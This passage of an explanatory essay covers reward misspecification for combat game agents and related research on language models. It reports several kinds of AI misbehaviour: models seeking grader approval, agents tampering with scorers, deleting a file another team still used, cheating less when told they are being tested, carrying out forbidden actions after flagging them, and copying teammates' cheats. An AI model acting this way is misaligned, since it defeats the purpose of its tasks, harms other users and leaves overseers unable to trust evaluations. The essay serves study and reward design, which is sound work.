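An agent can't collect a health-weighted end bonus repeatedly by circling, but the bonus does depend on the simulator's health count. A bug that restored health or prevented damage would raise the reward for a win, just as good play would.

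### More capable agents and worse results

Individual cases show that a proxy reward can fail, but not when. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran a controlled study of this question using four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true reward to represent what the designer wants, trained agents on a faulty proxy, and scored the agents on both.

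Their proxies had three types of fault:

- misweighting: the proxy measures the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights
- ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea
- scope: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time

A health bonus can have any of these faults. If c is too large, the reward is misweighted. If health left stands in for the chance of completing a run, the reward measures a different quantity from the one the designer cares about. If the reward covers one fight when the designer cares about forty, its scope is too narrow.

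Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the agents were by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some settings, the true reward dropped sharply once the agents passed a certain level of ability, because they switched to a different kind of behaviour.

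The clearest example is traffic merging onto a highway. The true reward was for short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the ramp so that highway traffic could keep moving fast.

An invented example shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose the stretch of road is 1,500 metres long, with ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp.

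| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
| Average journey, if the wait lasts five minutes | 60 s | at least 73 s |

When one car stops, each of the other ten gains 5 m/s, so the average speed rises. The average journey still gets longer, because the waiting car loses far more time than the others save. The longer it waits, the longer the average journey becomes, while the average speed stays at 27.3 m/s.

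The sudden drops matter for anyone who tests a reward on a weak agent. Proxy and true reward may rise together up to the threshold, so the problem wouldn't show in early results. The same could happen with a health weight. An agent that hasn't learned to block well can't carry out plan B, the defensive plan from earlier, so a weight of 1 may look harmless until a better agent learns to give up wins to keep more health.

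The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, since Pan and colleagues chose proxies they knew were faulty. It also didn't include a health bonus. Its finding about capability is probably the most useful part for combat agents, because it gives a reason to repeat the checks whenever the agent gets a larger network or longer training.

### A sound reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward describes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this behaviour in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to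 the end of the level.

This reward was correct, since an agent that ran past the coin in the new levels earned nothing for doing so. But in training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no basis for preferring the intended goal. In the new levels the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, which is how Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from an ordinary loss of ability in unfamiliar settings.

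A designer can often tell the two failures apart by comparing the reward for the unwanted behaviour with the reward for the intended behaviour. The circling boat scores higher than a boat that finishes, so the reward formula needs to change. In the coin example, the agent already scores higher when it collects the coin, so the designer can keep the formula but needs to change the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent failed much less often.

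A combat agent could fail in the same way. If it trains with a small health weight on easy fights, where the policy that avoids the most damage also wins every time, it may learn to avoid damage rather than to win. In a harder fight it might then block until it loses, even though attacking would clearly earn more reward. Lowering the health weight, which the designer would be tempted to blame, might not help, because avoiding damage would still win the easy fights.

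The Street Fighter II agents that repeated one attack and lost to unfamiliar characters are a less clear case. They earned low rewards in those fights, so the reward did not favour what they did. But there is no sign they were competently pursuing some other goal, and they may not have learned how to fight other characters.

### Models that aim at the grader

Language models can learn another goal that fits their training perfectly, which is to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

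As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give identical answers. Højmark and colleagues tell them apart by changing what the model believes. They write a large set of artificial documents stating, for example, that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a matching set stating the reverse. They train one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same task, and compare their behaviour. The more the copies differ in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

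The researchers could have put the same claims in the prompt, but they thought a model would probably not believe the implausible ones, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, a common way to repeat steps in code. They also thought a capable model might recognise the claims as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking that promise.

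| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. The 87% was close to the rate before the model read any documents, so the documents about completion did not make it less honest. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent in general, which is a reason to trust the difference between the copies more than the separate rates.

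The same trend appeared on questions with no moral content. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers set the grader's supposed style preferences, such as double quotation marks, against those of users or developers. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over training, so later versions hadn't just become more responsive to any document they read.

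This is the closest recent counterpart to Pan and colleagues' finding about training time. Longer training made the agents better at earning reward and more willing to favour the scoring process over their developers. Unlike in the traffic study, the documents created the conflict after training, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare a proxy with a true reward during the run.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model trained on a reward it can earn by cheating may therefore learn more than that particular cheat.

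vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3 using the same method, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers. The study was one person's course project, and the two models were trained differently, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. It does suggest that this kind of training will not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

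More varied training reduced the coin failure, but it may not help here. Moving the coin breaks its link to the right-hand wall, so the agent that runs right starts to lose reward. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward earns high reward in every environment the designers add. Training never gives it a lower score than a model that shares the developers' intentions.

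*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a small mathematical model of training, proposes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on a hundred different tasks, a habit suited to one of them earns reward only there, while thinking about the grader can help in all hundred. In the post's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start takes roughly the same multiple of extra variety to offset. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, and real training runs need not follow it, as the Olmo result illustrates.

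### How unrewarded habits spread

An agent can pick up a habit that earns no reward if the habit tends to accompany behaviour that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

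In the simplest case, each update makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a share p of responses has some trait, and let R₁ and R₀ be the average rewards of responses with and without it. The change in p is then proportional to the covariance between trait and reward, which is

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

If responses with the trait earn 0.1 more on average, the covariance is about 0.001 when 1% of responses have the trait and 0.025 when half do. The trait therefore spreads about 25 times faster when half of responses have it than when 1% do. If no response has it, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread. The formula depends on reward only through the difference in averages, which can exist without the trait causing it.

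The paper first tests this on a very small policy that picks from a fixed list of actions. A hidden quality score determined the reward, and the researchers gave some actions a trait whose correlation with quality varied. The reward function stayed the same, but the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The Price equation closely matched these changes.

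This is another possible explanation for odd habits in combat agents. If an agent happens to jump more in fights that it finishes with high health, a health bonus makes jumping more common, even if jumping doesn't help. The effect should fade as the algorithm compares more situations with and without the jump, but the small batches in hobby projects make chance correlations more likely.

A larger effort to measure such pressures began in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities researchers can compare and test, so that they can remove the cause instead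 of training against each bad behaviour as it appears. A combat designer faces the same problem on a smaller scale when an agent turns passive and any of four reward terms could be responsible.

### How often current models cheat

Developers of language models train against reward hacking, but their agents still do it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

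| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

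These rates show that reward hacking persists in the newest models, but the scenarios don't test health bonuses, so the rates don't measure how many wins an agent will give up for health. The scenarios also give an agent files, tools and rules to break, while a combat agent usually has a short list of legal moves and a score it can't edit.

The model with the lowest rate of cheating is among the strongest available, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that more capable agents do not always exploit their rewards more. This is probably because developers also changed how they train their models between versions. Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of capability by making the agent stronger while holding the faulty reward fixed, which a comparison of commercial models cannot do.

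The numbers are also less precise than they look. Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The choice of scenarios affects the results even more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas the two models had the same rate on Gray Swan's test.

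Some models also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In one environment that invited cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. A low rate in a test may understate how often a model cheats in real use, though this comparison covers a single environment.

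Another reason Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures as minimums is that it uses a second language model to look for cheating in each agent's reasoning and actions, and that model may miss some cases. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. According to The Decoder, every frontier model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. The institute warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model can find cheats that do more harm and are harder to detect.

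Seeing what other agents do can also change how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed a set of visible tests, which made the tests a proxy for a correct solution. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

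Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The agents were not trained between the two problems, so the reward could not have taught them to cheat the second time. Vaid attributes the difference to exposure alone.

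## Studies of how people design and check rewards

In many of the failures described so far, a designer wrote a formula and expected it to produce different behaviour. Researchers have studied how experts write rewards and which checks catch mistakes before training. None of these studies uses a health-weighted bonus, but several of the checks can be applied to one with a few lines of arithmetic.

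### Thirty experts and a small task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, including 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates, an hour to train an agent. The task, Hungry Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

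The participants wrote a reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have expressed the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' final rewards would lead a perfect learner to do the right thing, compared with only 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners.

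The main cause was rating situations one at a time, which 83% of the participants did. One participant rated being neither hungry nor thirsty at 1, being only hungry at 0.3, being only thirsty at −0.35 and being both at −1. The best policy under these seemingly sensible ratings is to stay at the water and keep drinking. By a rough calculation for a nine-step walk, an agent that goes to eat earns 0.13 per step even if it reaches the food without getting thirsty: about 2.7 on the way, 10 while eating and −9 on the thirsty walk back. If it stays at the water and is thirsty on one step in ten, it earns 0.17 per step.

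A combat designer who rates high health as good and low health as bad could make the same mistake by rewarding current health at every step. An end bonus avoids that mistake, but rating outcomes still doesn't determine how large the bonus should be, because any positive health weight c ranks a clean win above a narrow win and a narrow win above a loss.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and settings the designer used.

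Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the Hungry Thirsty reward. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the rewards changed almost completely. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this change may be noise among rewards that perform about equally well, but the largest differences persisted over 1,000 further runs. A health weight tuned at one discount factor may therefore need retuning at another.

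Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

The 68% may overstate how often people fit a reward to their own algorithm. Booth and colleagues compared each final reward with all the earlier ones under three algorithms, so an earlier reward had many chances to do better. They also didn't require the final reward to do better in the participant's own set-up, so some participants may have chosen a worse reward rather than one fitted to their algorithm.

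Beginners do not always struggle to specify rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people without AI expertise specified rewards about as accurately as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks had no randomness, so participants never had to decide how much risk a better outcome was worth, which is the hard part of designing a health bonus.

### Eight checks on published rewards

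In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | What a failing reward does | Result |
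|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Adds hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers added hints; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | Ranks a worse outcome above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Encourages unwanted behaviour seen in training | One subtle case, no catastrophic ones |
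| Missing outcomes | Ignores something that matters | No count |
| Redundant terms | Counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Comes from tuning against an agent's performance | 8 of 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Leaves out details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven reward functions scored the crash higher, because that car had collected so much reward for making progress.

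The basic health-weighted bonus passes this check, since every win earns more than every loss. The full reward in the Slay the Spire 2 project narrowly fails it, because a win with 1 of 70 HP left after eight turns totals about −1.04 before discounting, while a loss to a single blow from full health totals −1. The full reward also fails the redundancy check because it counts health twice.

The review covers one field and papers from 2021 or earlier, so its failure rates don't carry over to game rewards. A failed check also doesn't prove that a trained car drives badly. One of the rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

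### Finding the indifference point

The risk-tolerance check measures how likely a bad outcome has to be before a gamble no longer has the higher average reward. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing averages +4, so it scores better than staying parked, though most people would not prefer it. Driving and staying parked have the same average reward when the chance of a crash is one in six.

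Knox and colleagues applied the check to nine published rewards. Even the most cautious one gave a favorable score to driving that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

For a health bonus, the designer can run the check before training anything:

1. Choose a certain result, such as a win with 30% of health left.
2. Choose a gamble that ends either in a healthier win, such as one with 90% left, or in a loss.
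3. Decide the highest chance of losing that would make the gamble worth taking.
4. Calculate the chance of losing that the reward accepts, and compare the two.

If f₁ is the health left after the certain win, f₂ is the health left after the better win and q is the chance of losing, the standard formula is indifferent when

1 + cf₁ = (1 − q)(1 + cf₂) − q

which gives

q = c(f₂ − f₁) / (2 + cf₂)

For the 30% and 90% wins, the rewards described earlier accept very different risks:

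| Reward | Chance of losing it accepts |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Bonus with c = 0.1 | 3% |
| Bonus with c = 1 | 21% |
| Slay the Spire 2 project, effective c = 3 | 38% |
| DeepCrawl, with no fixed reward for winning | 67% |

A designer who chose c = 1 because it looked natural may be surprised to have approved losing one fight in five. To find a weight that matches a stated risk, the designer can turn the formula round:

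c = 2q / ((1 − q)f₂ − f₁)

Accepting a 5% chance of losing gives c = 0.18, and accepting 2% gives about 0.07. The value of c is sensitive to this choice, and few people can say with confidence which they would accept. Still, either choice rules out a weight of 1.

A second question tests whether a linear bonus is suitable. Suppose the same designer would accept a 10% chance of losing in order to finish with 40% health instead of 10%, because an agent at 10% is close to death in the next fight. That answer requires c = 0.77, more than four times the weight from the first question. No linear bonus fits both answers, but a bonus with c = 0.77 that stops growing at 45% health fits both almost exactly.

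Designers who value health as a resource for later fights can work out the acceptable risk from how often the agent completes the run at each health level, instead of relying on intuition.

The check covers the reward formula, but the training code may change the rewards before the agent learns from them. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a win worth 1.9 and a win worth 1.1 both become 1, and the health bonus disappears.

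### A score for agreement with the designer

The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have a person rank a set of complete episodes, then rank the same episodes by the total reward each would earn. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

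The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The successful drive, the parked car, the crash and the 90–10 gamble from Knox's example form six pairs. The reward orders five of them as a cautious person would and reverses the order of gambling and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 episodes, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart as well raised it to 95%. They also reported a lower mental workload. But the researchers derived the expert's ranking from the task's own score, so it had none of a real expert's mistakes or doubts. Participants also didn't have to write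 a reward.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The spread of results in the second group is what we would see if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups are so small.

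Both groups could see the total reward for every example, so the people without the coefficient could have counted the disagreements themselves. Having a single score seems to have helped the other group use information they already had. That group adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the group without the coefficient, so it didn't save much work. Agents trained with the game's default reward landed every time, and even the better group's results were well below that.

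To check a health bonus, the designer has to rank whole sets of fights, such as 90 narrow wins and 10 losses against 75 clean wins and 25 losses. Ranking single fights would not be enough, because if the designer prefers healthier wins and treats all losses as equal, every positive c gives a perfect coefficient of 1, including weights that would reduce wins by a third. The 2025 definition allows such rankings because it covers probability distributions over episodes, although participants in both studies saw only single episodes.

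The 2026 paper also includes an experiment on how much damage should count. Muslimani and colleagues used two methods to learn reward weights from examples of timid driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Both methods gave overtaking a weight of zero, but one set the collision penalty at 0.8 and the other at 2.4. The other weights were fixed, so the agents trained with each method's weights differed mainly in how heavily their rewards counted collisions.

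The agents with the heavier penalty tended to collide less, overtake less and finish in a worse position, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Given the exchange rate, we would expect agents to give up race results for safety in this way. The researchers compared the most timid version of each agent, which may have exaggerated the contrast with ordinary driving.

### Rewards written by language models

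Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. Eureka, a system from 2024, has GPT-4 write several reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve the best one. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka matched human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Eureka and two similar methods match or surpass rewards written by experts. Beating experts is a modest standard, though, because experts did poorly on Hungry Thirsty.

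These systems still need someone to say which trained agent is best. If a system selects agents by win rate, it will keep a health term only when the term helps agents learn to win. That is fine if the designer wants the term only as a learning aid. If health matters for its own sake, the selection score has to include it, and the designer again has to decide how many wins a given amount of health is worth. A stronger language model may write better code, but someone still has to supply that value.

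Automatic search could fit rewards to one algorithm even more closely than people do, because it tries many more candidates. Eureka-style methods also take a lot of compute, since every candidate reward needs a full training run.

Newer systems give the language model more than a final score. *RF-Agent* (2026) reports the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals during training, along with the success rate and episode length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also feeds training diagnostics back to the model and compares the process to debugging a program.

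*RDA* (2026) measures a trained policy's success separately from how well it follows the written instruction. To measure instruction-following, GPT-4.1 rates five videos of each policy, four times per video. In a combat game, this could expose an agent that wins by running out the clock when the designer asked for an aggressive fighter. It would work less well for detecting the effects of small differences in the health weight, which show up over hundreds of fights and not in five videos.

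### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Designers have several ways to keep a health bonus from causing problems. The closest tests use other kinds of reward or other tasks, and none of those listed here isolates the effect of a health-weighted end bonus in combat.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight | Limits how many wins the agent gives up | Weak health signal, which rescaled rewards can amplify again | Length bonuses for language models |
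| Capped bonus | Stops the agent saving health it doesn't need | A cap to choose | KataGo's bounded score term, with no run without it |
| Fading out | Leaves winning as the final goal | A schedule to choose, and habits that may remain | FightLadder's default settings, with no run without fading |
| Turn cost | Makes stalling expensive | A second exchange rate | Halina and Guzdial's fighting agents |
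| Potential-based term | Can speed up learning without changing the best policy | Can't make the agent value health | Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids |
| Health limit | Replaces a weight with a stated standard | Training can collapse if the limit is out of reach | Roy and colleagues' navigation tasks |
| Separate logs | Shows which part of the behaviour is changing | Fixes nothing alone | The fight-length graph in the Slay the Spire 2 project |

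A cap is often a better choice than a smaller weight. A bonus with c = 1 that stops growing at half health can make an agent give up at most 20% of the wins it could achieve, the same limit as an uncapped bonus with c = 0.5, but it puts more of its weight on low health. To finish with 40% of health instead of 10%, an agent with the capped bonus accepts a 12.5% chance of losing, compared with 7% under the smaller weight. To finish with 90% instead of 30%, it accepts 8%, compared with 12%. However, an agent that always finishes above the cap learns nothing more about saving health, even if the designer would still like it to.

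Whether to fade out the bonus depends on its purpose. A bonus that is only a learning aid can shrink to zero. When a reward term reflects a real goal, such as avoiding collisions, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as a self-driving car learns to drive. They argue that a heavy penalty from the start could teach a poor driver to stay parked. They did not test this proposal, but the same reasoning applies to a combat agent that learns to block before it learns to attack.

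The bonus should fade gradually. If the designer removes it suddenly, clean wins return less than the value function predicts, and the algorithm discourages winning moves until its predictions adjust. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare FightLadder's default fading schedule with constant coefficients, so their experiments show only that agents can learn to win with fading.

Designers also have to set any per-turn penalty relative to the value of health. With c = 1, a maximum of 70 HP and no other health term, each HP left at the end adds about 0.014 to the reward. If the penalty is 0.01 per turn, the agent will take one extra turn to save 1 HP, but not two. Subtracting the penalty only from the reward for a win removes the incentive to lose quickly, as long as the fight can't last so long that a win becomes worth less than a loss.

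A potential-based term suits a designer who cares only about wins. A health limit suits a designer who knows what level of health is acceptable but can't say how many wins that health is worth. Both methods need the end-of-fight corrections described earlier.

Logging the rewards separately is the easiest remedy and makes the others easier to judge. Knox recommends keeping the true reward and any shaping reward in separate functions and plotting both totals during training. If the shaped total rises while the true one falls, the agent is learning to earn shaping reward in ways that make it worse at the task. For a designer who cares only about winning, the true total is the win rate. If the win rate falls while health after wins rises, the health weight is probably too high. If fights get longer and neither measure improves, the agent may be stalling.

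Average health after wins can mislead a designer who looks at it alone. Suppose an agent wins half its fights with 20% of its health left and half with 80%, for an average of 50%. If it starts losing all the close fights, the average rises to 80%, although the agent hasn't saved any health. An average over all fights, with each loss counted as zero, would fall from 50% to 40%.
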